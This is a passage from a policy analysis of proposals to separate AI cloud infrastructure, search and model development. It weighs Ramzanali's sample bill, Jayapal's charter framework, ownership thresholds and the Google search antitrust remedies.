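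Not every proposal that mentions separation would separate compute from models. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would put half the stock of the biggest AI companies into a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, refers to a requirement that some companies separate their AI business from the rest, but it counts data centres, AI chips and large models all as AI business. Google could apparently comply by moving Gemini and its AI data centres into one new company, which would leave the conflict of interest between them unchanged.

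### Ramzanali's sample bill

The bill first defines a "covered cloud service provider" as any company that offers infrastructure or platform services, or anyone who owns, controls or has a "beneficial interest" in such a company. The definition therefore covers both Amazon and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It has no minimum size, because Ramzanali sees no meaningful small competitors in the cloud market and would hold newcomers to the same standard.

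Twelve months after the bill became law, a covered provider could no longer own, control or have a beneficial interest in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished online software. The only exception would be AI that a provider uses purely to improve its own operations and does not offer to customers. A model that adjusts data centre cooling would presumably qualify.

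A company counts as controlling another if it has any of the following:

- 25% of the shares
- a right to 25% of the profits
- a right to 25% of the assets if the company is wound up
- the power to choose 25% of the directors
- any other form of control recognised in the federal rules for screening foreign investment

The test for profits is useful because a test that counted only shares might not have covered the largest partnership in the industry. When Ramzanali wrote, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it a claim to 49% of future profits, up to a limit.

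A company has a "beneficial interest" in another if it has access to the other's competitively sensitive information or can affect its strategic decisions, regardless of what percentage it owns. Ramzanali took this idea from the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a bill Jayapal introduced in 2021 that never became law.

The bill also bars anyone from working for a cloud provider and for a business it must stay out of at the same time, whether as a director, an employee or a contractor. Existing law is much narrower. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique of the Sanders bill, explains that Section 8 of the Clayton Act stops one person from serving as an officer or director of two competing firms. Section 8 does not mention ordinary employees, and a cloud company and its customer may not be competitors.

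The wider ban would stop companies from placing employees in each other's teams, a practice that Federal Trade Commission staff found in at least one partnership. Read literally, it would also stop an outside security consultant from working for AWS and Anthropic in the same month, which is very unlikely to be the aim.

The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could enforce the bill. Individuals and companies, including competing developers, could also sue over violations that harmed them and collect three times their losses.

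### Three problems in the text

The ban covers any business that "sells or otherwise makes available" an AI model, no matter who made it. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers Claude and other companies' models to cloud customers, would fall under it, as would the equivalent services at Microsoft and Google. Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026. The ban could therefore close one of Anthropic's main sales channels, even though the law is meant to make the company more independent.

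Anthropic would keep some of those customers. As Ramzanali points out, almost any model can run in a cloud without the built-in connection, though less conveniently. A drafter could also let cloud companies resell models in which they have no stake. But that exception would need a neutrality rule, because the owner of a marketplace can still decide which models appear at the top.

A second problem is that the definition of an AI model is too broad for a rule about frontier models. It includes any component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, so a spam filter would count. This may not matter much for a general cloud law, since Ramzanali wants to separate the cloud from finished software anyway, but a frontier rule needs a narrower definition. The Sanders bill covers only models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations,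 and requires the Treasury to adjust that number each year as training methods improve.

The third problem is that "beneficial interest" could cover an ordinary supply contract. A company that sells Anthropic more than $100 billion of compute will learn roughly how much Anthropic plans to train and when, which is competitively sensitive information even if the supplier owns no shares. Read literally, the bill could forbid cloud companies from serving their largest AI customers. A drafter could fix this by counting only information that a company receives as an investor. Another part of the bill already bars cloud companies from using customers' private usage data for other business decisions.

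### Jayapal's charter

Ramzanali's bill would let anyone start an AI company and would punish those who broke the ownership rules. Jayapal would instead require every AI company to get a federal charter first, as Swenson (2026) explains in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*. The charter is modeled on the one American national banks need, which comes with constant federal supervision and limits on what else a bank may own.

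A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would supervise the companies and manage federal safety tests. Congress would approve the largest companies. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. Companies would have to reserve board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and their executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

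One condition of the charter would separate infrastructure from systems. Others would keep AI companies out of search and social media and bar them from owning retail, banking or pharmaceutical businesses. The framework also prohibits interlocking executive boards, exclusive bundling deals and cross-equity stakes (shareholdings between companies that are supposed to be separate). Broadband Breakfast mentions no minimum size for these stakes, so even a tiny one might break the rule.

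Jayapal's reasons are broader than competition in the cloud. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she argues that market structure and the pursuit of profit drive AI's other harms, from unsafe chatbots to surveillance. She expects separation to let more responsible models emerge. That may happen, but a smaller independent developer also has to earn money and could be just as careless. Congress could adopt the framework's safety requirements and the separation independently of each other.

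With a charter, the regulator can ask for a full list of owners and contracts before the company opens for business, and refuse the charter if the answer is unsatisfactory, whereas under Ramzanali's bill somebody has to discover the violation and go to court. But a charter also gives the government power over who may develop AI at all, and a company that falls out with the regulator could lose its whole business. Jayapal intends that threat, since companies that refuse the terms or endanger the public "would get shut down".

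The framework has not yet been introduced as a bill, and it does not define "AI company". The term could cover only developers of large models, or it could also include a chip designer, a data-centre owner or a start-up that adapts a free model for use by dentists. Every company that met the definition would need a charter and have to obey all the ownership limits.

Amazon's case shows why the definition of "AI company" matters. In an interview on 1 December 2026, Jayapal said that AWS would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). If Amazon kept the cloud, it could also keep its online shop, provided that only model developers count as AI companies. If owners of AI infrastructure count too, Amazon would have to give up the shop, because AI companies would not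 be allowed to own retail businesses.

### What would happen to each company?

The table applies the four proposals to the companies as they stood at the end of 2026. For the AI Now Institute, it uses two of the institute's options: keeping cloud companies out of foundation models, and keeping chip designers from investing in developers. "Cloud or Nova" means the company would have to choose between its cloud business and its Nova models. Much of the table is interpretation, especially in Jayapal's column.

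| Company | Narechania and Sitaraman | Ramzanali | AI Now Institute | Jayapal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud, or Nova and AI applications | Cloud, or all businesses that use AI models or sell online software; Anthropic shares if they bring influence or sensitive information | Cloud or Nova | Cloud or Nova; would also have to sell its Anthropic shares |
| Google | Cloud, or Gemini and AI applications such as search | Cloud, or Gemini, search and online software; Anthropic shares as for Amazon | Cloud or Gemini | Infrastructure or Gemini; would also have to sell its Anthropic shares |
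| Microsoft | Cloud, or its own models and AI applications | Cloud, or its own models and online Office; 27% of OpenAI counts as control | Cloud or its own models | Cloud or its own models; would also have to sell its OpenAI and Anthropic shares |
| Nvidia | Little effect on a chip designer | Covered if it offers cloud services or has influence over a cloud company | Could not invest in OpenAI or Anthropic | Chips or models; would also have to sell its shares in developers |
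| Meta | Probably no effect, if it rents out no compute | No effect, if it rents out no compute | No effect from these two options | Data centres or Llama, if the rule covers private data centres |
| A developer that builds its own data centres | Probably no effect | No effect until it offers cloud services | No effect from these two options | Data centres or models, on the same condition |

Ramzanali's column includes Nvidia because by 2025 it had entered the cloud market and was an investor in the specialised cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius. The definition of a covered provider includes anyone with a beneficial interest in a cloud company, so Nvidia could fall under the bill even if it closed its own cloud service. OpenAI was also an investor in CoreWeave. If its shares gave it influence or sensitive information there, OpenAI would count as a cloud provider and could no longer develop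 models. The same conflict exists when a developer owns part of its supplier, but a drafter who wanted to protect independent developers might not expect the bill to cover one.

### Data centres that nobody else can rent

Ramzanali deliberately excludes private clouds, computers that a company uses only for itself, such as Meta's AI data centres. Companies of every size run their own computers, and a ban would be very hard to enforce. A private data centre also has no outside customers for its owner to treat badly. Ramzanali acknowledges that the exclusion leaves this kind of vertical integration in place.

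The rule also leaves a way out for the companies it is meant to break up. Google could stop renting out its computers and keep them all for Gemini. With no cloud customers, it would no longer be covered by the ban, and it would still own its chips, data centres, models and search engine. The rule would have led to the kind of refusal to supply that it was supposed to prevent, and Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's compute by 2033, would have to find that capacity elsewhere.

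How likely this is depends on the company. Amazon earns most of its profits from the cloud and would probably sell almost anything else first. Google would lose more than Amazon by giving up its frontier models. A drafter could prevent this by requiring a company that leaves the cloud business to sell it as a working business, including its data centres.

If Jayapal's rule covers private data centres, no developer could build its own, and all would have to rent. That would remove the integrated competitors, but it would also take away the option to build, which is an independent developer's best protection against a supplier that overcharges. The outcome would then depend on whether enough cloud companies were left to compete for its business. The AI Now Institute mentions a similar idea, stopping large technology companies from owning data centres, but a rule limited to those companies would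 leave an independent developer free to build.

A developer with its own data centres may rent out part of them, as SpaceX did when it supplied Anthropic while owning the competing Grok models. Under Ramzanali's bill, this might make SpaceX a cloud provider that has to give up Grok. That depends on whether a large private lease counts as cloud computing, which the bill defines as on-demand access to a shared pool of computers. If it does, developers with spare capacity would have a strong reason to leave it idle. An exception for occasional or short-term leases would avoid this waste, but it would need a size limit, or a large cloud company could reorganise its business as a series of such leases.

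### How large a share is too large?

A rule against investing in developers needs a threshold. The proposals range from banning any shareholding, as Jayapal's framework appears to do, to banning only control. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a campaign plan from Michigan, would make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta divest "controlling interests" in frontier AI. The plan cites Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI as problems. But if "controlling" has its ordinary meaning, the companies could keep those stakes, because neither gives its owner control of the developer.

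Ramzanali's 25% threshold is stricter, but on its own it would catch only one of the three largest cloud stakes:

| Stake | Size | Over 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | No |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% | No |
| Amazon in Anthropic, if it converts all its loans | 23.6% | No |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | about 27% | Yes |

Microsoft could also get under the limit by selling a little over 2% of OpenAI and keeping the rest. This is why the test for beneficial interest in Ramzanali's bill matters so much. Under that test, Amazon could own 14.6% of Anthropic only if the shares gave it no influence and no sensitive information.

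No ownership threshold is obviously right on economic grounds. The break-even stake in the earlier worked example started at 40%, but any stake was enough to break even when the cloud company could resell all the freed capacity. This is a reason to set a low threshold, at least while chips are scarce.

With a threshold of zero, however, a cloud company's pension fund could break the law by buying a stock index fund, because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly. Allowing stakes of up to a few percent, without voting rights or special access to information, would avoid such accidental violations and leave the cloud company little reason to favour the developer.

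The drafter also has to decide whose shares to add together. Amazon and Google own 28% of Anthropic between them, but Ramzanali's separation rule counts each company's stake separately. That seems right if the worry is that one supplier will favour its own investment. But the rule doesn't cover the case where several suppliers own parts of the same developer and none of them wants a newcomer to succeed.

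### Credits, loans and warrants

Cloud companies have many ways to get the benefits of a shareholding without holding shares. If a law covers only shares, they will presumably use those instead.

Convertible loans like Amazon's to Anthropic are usually counted as though the lender had already converted them into shares. Even then, Amazon's stake would be 23.6%, so the threshold would still need to be lower to cover it.

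**Warrants.** A warrant is a right to buy new shares later at a price agreed today. Its owner gains when the developer's value rises, much as a shareholder does. Ramzanali's bill does not mention warrants, and a company could argue that it holds no stock until it uses them. The Sanders bill defines equity as shares in a corporation or an interest in a partnership's capital or profits, which leaves the same gap. Since that bill taxes shares, it can apply the tax again when a company issues new ones. An ownership ban has to cover warrants from the day the cloud company receives them, because the temptation to favour the developer begins then.

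Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. Ramzanali's bill covers rights to profits but does not mention revenue. The distinction makes little economic sense here, because a company that gets 20% of a developer's sales gains whenever the developer wins a customer from a competitor, even if the developer loses money on that customer. But a rule that counted every payment linked to sales would also cover the fee a marketplace charges for reselling a model. The rule could exclude such fees by counting only payments on sales that the cloud company did not handle itself.

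**Cloud credits.** A credit lets a developer use a set amount of computing without paying cash. Cloud companies give credits to start-ups as free trials, and have also included them in large investments. Ramzanali reports that some credits come with exclusivity conditions, and that small cloud companies find credits harder to offer. The sample bill treats credits as a pricing problem, and its neutrality section bans them, along with volume discounts, for all customers. The ban is simple to enforce, but it would take free computing away from students and small companies to stop a practice that mostly matters in large deals. A narrower rule could count credits as an investment only when the developer gives shares or exclusivity in return.

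### Shares that companies already own

Ramzanali's bill makes no exception for existing holdings, so companies would have twelve months to get rid of them. Halfway through that year, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would publish a list of common infrastructure and platform services. The duty to separate would apply with or without the list, so a slow agency could not delay it. But companies with hundreds of connected cloud products would have only six months to use the list before the deadline.

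A year is short for sales of this size. A buyer that knew Microsoft had to sell its OpenAI shares by a fixed date could wait and offer less. Microsoft would get a better price with a longer period, but the conflict of interest would also last longer, and the companies would have more time to lobby for repeal. The Michigan plan includes "a defined transition period" but doesn't specify its length.

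Letting companies keep what they already own would avoid forced sales, but it would also protect the largest investors from new competition. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would keep their stakes in today's leading developers, and only newcomers would be barred from financing the next one the same way.

Amazon could separate a whole business such as AWS without finding a buyer, by giving shares in the new cloud company to its own shareholders. At first, the same people would own both companies. Large investment managers might keep substantial stakes in both for years, and under Ramzanali's definitions a manager with influence over AWS could itself count as a covered provider. A drafter would probably want to exempt diversified funds, since otherwise the bill could stop ordinary retirement savings from including both a cloud company and a model developer.

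Amazon's shares in Anthropic gain votes when Amazon sells them, so a sale would also give the buyers voting power that Amazon never had. Anthropic's founders would still keep formal control.

Contracts would remain in force after the sale. None of the proposals would stop an independent cloud company from selling compute to an independent developer, as long as the drafter fixes the problem with sensitive information. Anthropic would still have to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Amazon would no longer gain as a shareholder from Anthropic's success, but Anthropic would depend on Amazon's computers as much as before.

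### Who would pay for the next model?

Training frontier models costs so much that developers might be unable to replace cloud and chip companies as investors. A strict ban would have blocked Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic, Microsoft's $11.9 billion investment in OpenAI and Anthropic's sale of $26 billion of shares to its suppliers in November 2026. If developers then had to train smaller models or sell themselves outright to a company like Google, the rule would have reduced competition.

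Ramzanali responds that a divestiture need not make anyone poorer, because the parent company receives the value of the business in money. Some investors and former executives have long argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be worth more if they were broken up, partly because customers may hesitate to buy cloud services from a company they compete with. This may reassure Amazon's shareholders, but it does little for a developer that needs $10 billion next year. None of the three companies has tried a breakup, which is a little odd if it would obviously be profitable.

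Selling old shares takes no money away from the developer. If Amazon sells its stake to a pension fund, the fund pays Amazon, and Anthropic keeps the $18 billion it has already received. But the developer would lose future investment from its suppliers. Selling so many shares at once could also push down their price, making it more expensive for the developer to raise money for a while.

Raising money in future would probably also cost the developer more. In the earlier example, the cloud provider paid $4 billion for shares, but its profits on the developer's cloud spending reduced the net cost to $2.8 billion. If an ordinary fund would pay no more than $2.8 billion for the same shares, the developer would have to sell about 43% more of them to raise $4 billion. However, it could buy its compute from whoever offered the best price.

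The objection is much more serious for new developers than for Anthropic, which can now raise money on the stock market and so could probably bear this cost. A new developer with no revenue has fewer choices. Ramzanali cites research that the three large cloud companies invest in start-ups at rates comparable to the biggest venture-capital firms, so a ban would remove some of the most active investors at the stage when new competitors appear.

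Developers could still get some of this money without the same conflict of interest. A supplier could lend to a developer at a fixed rate or let it pay for compute later, and would earn the same interest however many customers the developer won from its competitors. But the supplier could lose its money if the developer failed, so it would still have some reason to protect the developer. A developer that owes its supplier billions may also have to do what the supplier wants. Small shareholdings without votes or access to private information would carry less of that risk, and Ramzanali's text seems to allow them. They would not replace investments on the scale of Amazon's, but they could help a start-up through its first years.

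## What would a rule keeping model investors out of search say?

Two American proposals would put search engines and AI models under separate owners, one by restricting a search company and the other by restricting AI companies. In the Google search case, the Justice Department asked a court to stop Google from owning shares in competing AI companies, though Google could have kept its own Gemini models. Jayapal's charter would bar AI companies from the search business, so Google would have to choose between Gemini and its search engine.

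### What search gives a model developer

Google used its huge search audience to launch AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries of search results, in 2024. A Google executive testified that people who use the summaries search more and are more satisfied, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). American search queries had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the launch, so the model seems to help the search engine too.

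Search also supplies information that a model lacks. A language model is trained on a fixed collection of text, which contains nothing about later events, and it may produce a false answer when it has no facts to draw on. Retraining takes weeks or months, so developers use grounding, in which software looks up the user's question in an outside source, often a search engine's index of web pages, and passes the results to the model. Poor search results then lead to poor answers. OpenAI had so much trouble with the quality of outside search suppliers that it began building its own index. Google had also declined its request for a grounding partnership.

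Google supplies search results to some competitors. It lets Meta ground its models in them, and it sells grounding to cloud customers. But the Gemini app also gets material that outside customers don't, from search features such as Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts.

Khan's argument about protected profits fits search much better than the cloud, because the court found that Google had earned monopoly profits from search advertising. Google can spend those profits on training Gemini, while OpenAI has to keep raising money from investors.

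### Why a search monopolist might invest in chatbots

Chatbots could take users away from search engines, so a search monopolist has good reason to want influence over the companies that make them. Suppose a developer plans a free search feature that would add $1 billion a year to its profit and cost the search company $3 billion a year in advertising profit. The search company could pay the developer $2 billion a year to drop it. Each company would then be $1 billion a year better off than if the feature had launched, and users would not get the feature.

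An open payment of this kind between competitors would probably be illegal. An investment on generous terms or cheap compute could have the same effect and be much harder to recognise.

Owning shares in the developer slightly reduces the search company's incentive to stop the feature. With a 13.4% stake, the size of Google's in Anthropic, it would recover $134 million of its $3 billion loss. The danger is that an investor may hear about the developer's plans early and get a chance to object. Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and its investment has not kept Anthropic from competing with search, since the court named Claude among the chatbots that people now use instead of searching.

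### What the Justice Department asked for

The closest thing to a test of a search rule is the case the Justice Department and a group of states brought against Google in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. The court then had to decide on remedies.

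In November 2024 the government asked for several remedies, including a forced sale of Google's Chrome browser. It also sought to bar Google from holding any investment or interest in a search competitor, a company that distributes search engines or a "rival query-based AI product", according to the Justice Department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). This would have forced Google to sell its shares in Anthropic, but it would not have applied to Gemini, which is Google's own product.

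Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that a forced sale would depress its market value and make it harder to develop new products, in a filing quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025). It also warned that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, as the journalist Jody Godoy reported.

Anthropic had its own interests to protect, but the point about Microsoft is a good argument against making such a rule by court order. An order in this case could bind only Google, so Microsoft could have kept both its Bing search engine and its share of OpenAI. A law that applied to every search company would avoid this problem.

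The Justice Department withdrew the request on 7 March 2025. It said evidence it had gathered for the remedies hearing indicated a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", but did not specify those consequences. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that prosecutors had acknowledged Anthropic's concerns. The department still worried that Google could use its money to influence AI companies. Its new proposal would let Google keep its existing shares but require it to notify the government before making further AI investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025).

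The notification duty covered any new stake, joint venture, partnership or collaboration with a company that controlled a generative AI product, or the expansion of an existing one. Google would have had to give the government 30 days to review each deal. Merger law already required notice of many deals above a size threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025, so the duty would mainly have added smaller deals.

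### What the court ordered

In September 2025 Judge Mehta rejected even the notification duty. Google had broken the law through exclusive contracts, not by buying or investing in companies. A court can stop a company from repeating an offence or keeping the benefits, but it can't use the case to prevent unrelated offences.

The decision therefore provides little evidence on whether Google's AI shareholdings are harmful, because the judge did not need to settle that question. Congress could pass a law on the subject without first proving that anyone had broken an existing one.

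The order does cover Google's AI products, although nobody had shown that Google monopolised AI. Judge Mehta wanted to prevent its dominance in search from carrying over to chatbots. Google itself had proposed limits on its contracts for Gemini and Google Assistant on Android phones. Under the order, which applies to both products as well as to Search and Chrome, Google may not:

- refuse a phone maker its Play Store, or any other Google app, unless the phone maker also distributes one of these products
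- make payments for one of its apps depend on the placement of another
- make revenue-sharing payments depend on a partner keeping one of these products in place for more than a year
- stop a partner from also distributing a competing search engine, browser or AI product

Google may still pay for placement. A phone maker can take Google's money to install Gemini, as long as it remains free to install ChatGPT as well. According to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*, the judge thought a complete ban on payments would hurt phone makers, browser developers and consumers, but said he would reconsider it if competition did not recover.

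The judge also refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in its own products. Meta puts its AI into Instagram and WhatsApp, xAI puts Grok into the social network X, and Microsoft puts Copilot into Bing, so he thought a ban on Google alone would handicap it against its competitors. Again, this argument counts more against a special rule for Google than against a general law.

Google kept Chrome and its Android operating system. It must share some search data with competitors and sell them search results largely on ordinary commercial terms while they develop their own technology. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the court issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025, and it runs for six years, with a committee of technical experts helping to enforce it.

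### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argued that without such a ban, Google could use the proceeds of its past conduct to buy the next set of defaults (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). A ban could change how Google distributes Gemini, but it wouldn't require Google to sell any shares in AI companies.

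Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it won its position through "competition on the merits", as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. If it succeeds, the restrictions on its Gemini contracts would presumably end too, since they rest on that finding. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

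Google and the government disagree about what the existing order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's complaint to the trial court that the government is demanding measures that go beyond the order.

### Jayapal's ban on search and social media

Under Jayapal's framework, no company with an AI charter could take part in search or social media, even if no one had broken antitrust law. She wants to make sure that "AI isn't baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses", as she wrote in The Capitol Forum, and that companies don't train models on data from tracking people online.

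The ban would affect more companies than the Justice Department's request would. Google would have to choose between Gemini and search, and Microsoft between its own models and Bing. Meta would have to choose between its Llama models and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, even if it never ran a search engine. The conditions would also apply to companies worth less than $1 billion, although these could get their charters from the new federal authority instead of Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast.

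It isn't clear what "taking part" in search means. Microsoft licenses models from OpenAI for use in Bing. If the ban covers only ownership, OpenAI could keep supplying them once Microsoft sold its shares. If it also covers supply, a search engine could not buy a model from any chartered company and might have to remove its AI summaries. Jayapal's remark about AI being "baked into" platforms suggests the stricter reading. But her framework also refers to separating AI companies from big technology monopolies, which sounds more like a rule about ownership.

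### The conflict-of-interest test

Jayapal took a different approach in the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which the House Judiciary Committee approved in 2021. The bill applied only to dominant online platforms and would have stopped them from owning businesses that created a conflict of interest, meaning that ownership gave the platform both the incentive and the ability to favour its own business over competitors or shut them out.

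Google's ownership of Gemini would probably fail this test. Google profits when people choose Gemini over ChatGPT, and it controls the search page where many of them look for information. Its stake in Anthropic is a less obvious case. Google could place Claude above ChatGPT in its search results, but it has little reason to, because Gemini competes with both.

The test is also poorly suited to the risk that a search company will pay developers to stay out of its market. In the earlier example, the search engine treats every other business fairly, and the harm comes from a feature that the developer never builds. A ban on holding shares in potential competitors, like the one the Justice Department first proposed, would address that risk more directly.

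With this test, Congress would not have to list forbidden businesses in advance, which matters when products change every few months. But the regulator would have to prove an incentive and an ability each time, and Google could dispute both for years. Jayapal's charter has the simpler rule, provided that search can be clearly defined.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about yesterday's election. The answer can't be in the model's training data, so the model writes a search query and sends it to a search engine or an index of web pages. It then uses the results to write an answer, usually with links to its sources.

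If the same person asks Google, the search engine first finds and ranks relevant pages. A version of Gemini then summarises the results, and Google shows the summary above the links if it expects the summary to be useful. AI Mode, a newer feature, lets users explore a subject further, and they tend to ask longer questions there than in ordinary search.

ChatGPT and Google both combine a search index with a language model. The main difference is that ChatGPT starts with the model and Google starts with the index. Witnesses from both companies told the court that search engines and chatbots partly overlap. People also use chatbots to write code and make images, which traditional search engines don't do.

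A law could try to draw the line in several places:

| Definition of a search engine | Google Search | ChatGPT with web search | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| It mainly shows a ranked list of links | Yes | No | Google could escape by replacing the links with AI answers |
| It answers questions with current information from the web | Yes | Yes | Covers most useful chatbots |
| Its owner runs an index of the web | Yes | Yes, once OpenAI uses its own index | Punishes developers for becoming independent of Google |
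| It has a dominant share of general search | Yes | No | Someone has to decide whether chatbots belong in the same market |

The second definition would do the most damage. Under Jayapal's ban, a chatbot could not look anything up on the web, or at least its developer could not include web search in its own product. Users would get outdated or invented answers more often.

The definition based on an index would forbid OpenAI from finishing its own index, so OpenAI would have to buy search results from Google or Microsoft. This weakens the case for the definition, which is that an index is expensive to build and other companies depend on it.

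A rule limited to dominant search companies seems the most workable of the four. It would apply to Google today but let OpenAI keep its search index. It would need regular review, because a chatbot might one day become the main way people find information, and the rule should then cover the company behind it too. In 2025 the court treated chatbots and search engines as separate markets because chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, although it expected the two to become more alike.

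### Separate companies would still compete

Separation would change incentives less in search than in the cloud. A cloud company that owned no model would no longer compete with the developers it supplies. A search company without a model would still lose users to ChatGPT, so it might still refuse to sell search results to OpenAI.

A ban on joint ownership would therefore also need a neutrality rule, at least until chatbots had other good sources of web results. The court's order already includes something close to one: it requires Google to sell search results to qualified competitors for a limited period.

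The separated search company would need a model for its AI summaries, and it could probably buy one. Microsoft already uses OpenAI's models in Bing. Perplexity, a start-up that answers questions from web sources, adapts models from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek. Google would lose some convenience, because it builds AI Overviews on a custom version of Gemini and has a fast search system designed for grounding AI answers in search results. Google could still cooperate with an independent Gemini company under contract, but would have less reason to give it better access than anyone else.

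### Is AI already the new competition?

The best argument against any search rule is that chatbots have given Google a serious competitor. No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. The court found that AI companies kept overtaking one another, that newcomers like DeepSeek had gained tens of millions of users within weeks, and that investors were supplying plenty of money.

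Google's search audience had not made Gemini the most popular chatbot either. These are Google's own estimates of daily queries in March 2025:

| Chatbot | Daily queries | Share of these six |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | 71% |
| Meta AI | more than 200 million | 12% |
| Gemini app | 140 million | 8% |
| Grok | 75 million | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 50 million | 3% |
| Perplexity | 30 million | 2% |

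The figures are old for such a fast-moving market, and they leave out the AI answers in Google Search, where Google's advantage is greatest. Still, they show that a company without a search engine could build a very large audience.

Supporters of stronger remedies reply that competition among chatbots had not yet weakened Google in search. The court found that no existing competitor had taken market share from Google and no new one had entered the market. The Justice Department argued during the case that Google's new contracts for distributing Gemini followed "a similar playbook" to the illegal search contracts. Competing chatbots had been included on some phones, but were not always easy to find or use. Motorola agreed to install Perplexity on new phones, but not on the home screen, and users could not start it by voice.

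In an interview for *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, called the remedies cowardice. He was criticizing two judges, the second of whom had declined to break up Google's advertising technology business. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University put more of the blame on the government, which he thought had brought too little engineering evidence to answer Google's claims that separation was nearly impossible. Kshirsagar's criticism seems more useful, because a future law would face the same claims.

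If chatbots are the main competition to search, it makes sense to let Google build one, but not necessarily to let it buy shares in the others, since a monopolist has the most to gain from influence over the companies that threaten it. But in early 2025 a ban would have taken funding from Anthropic, which had about 3% of the American chatbot market by OpenAI's estimate, while OpenAI had about 85%. Protecting competition with Google could therefore have reduced competition with OpenAI. The loss of funding would now fall mainly on newer developers, as it would under a ban on cloud investors.

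## Can a rule prevent exclusive control of training data?

Google's advantages over other AI developers include its shares in some of them and its records of what people search for and which results they click. No competitor can collect as many of these records. A rule against exclusive control of data would let Google keep both its search engine and Gemini, but might require it to share the records or stop training its models on them.

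A US court and the European Commission have ordered Google to share search data with competitors, including chatbot developers. But frontier models also learn from many other kinds of data, and a rule that works for search data may not prevent exclusive control of them.

### Who controls the data?

Two developers can train on the same newspaper archive without using it up, whereas they can't use the same chip at the same moment. Economists call goods like the archive non-rival. All the data in the table below is non-rival, so if a developer can't get some of it, the cause is a contract, a technical barrier or another company's ownership of the service that produces the data.

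| Data | Who controls it | What can make it exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Website owners | Technology, such as logins and blocks on crawlers (programs that copy web pages) |
| Licensed archives of news, books or pictures | Publishers and other rights holders | Contract |
| Users' conversations with a chatbot, and their corrections | The chatbot's developer | Ownership of the chatbot |
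| Search queries and clicks | The search company | Ownership of the search engine |
| Customers' files in a cloud | The customer, though the cloud company stores them | Contract and access controls |
| Text and code that a model generates | The model's developer and its users | Terms of use and limits on access |

Public web text is the most open of these, but a search company may still get more of it than other companies. A newspaper that depends on visitors from Google has good reason to admit Google's crawler even if it blocks everyone else's. Google's web index appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest competitor's, according to KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University. Google has also spent many years and a lot of money on crawling, so special access probably explains only part of the gap.

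Developers can learn what people want from a chatbot by studying users' conversations, and where it failed by studying their corrections. OpenAI probably has the most conversations, since ChatGPT was by far the most used chatbot in Google's 2025 estimates. A rule about search data would mainly affect Google, but a rule about conversations would mainly affect OpenAI, which no cloud company controls.

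The main danger with cloud customers' files is that the cloud company will misuse them. A hospital that stores patient records with Amazon doesn't expect Amazon to train its Nova models on them. If a cloud company could train on all its customers' files, it would have data that no independent developer could buy.

Exclusive control is hardest to maintain over model-generated data. Developers can forbid competitors to train on their models' answers, and OpenAI cut off Cursor over worries about such copying. But anyone with a good open-weight model can generate as much text as they can afford.

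### Does exclusive data give a lasting advantage?

Exclusive control of data probably does give a search company an advantage over its competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google's exclusive contracts had let it see far more queries than any competitor. Google used those queries to improve its results, which attracted more advertising money and more users, who supplied more queries. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes a similar advantage in Europe, where Google has had more than 90% of the market for decades.

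The advantage is greatest for unusual searches. Suppose a search engine wants to know which of two pages people prefer for a certain query, and that preferences are in fact about evenly divided. If it has seen the query n times, the typical error in its estimate is

0.5 ÷ √n

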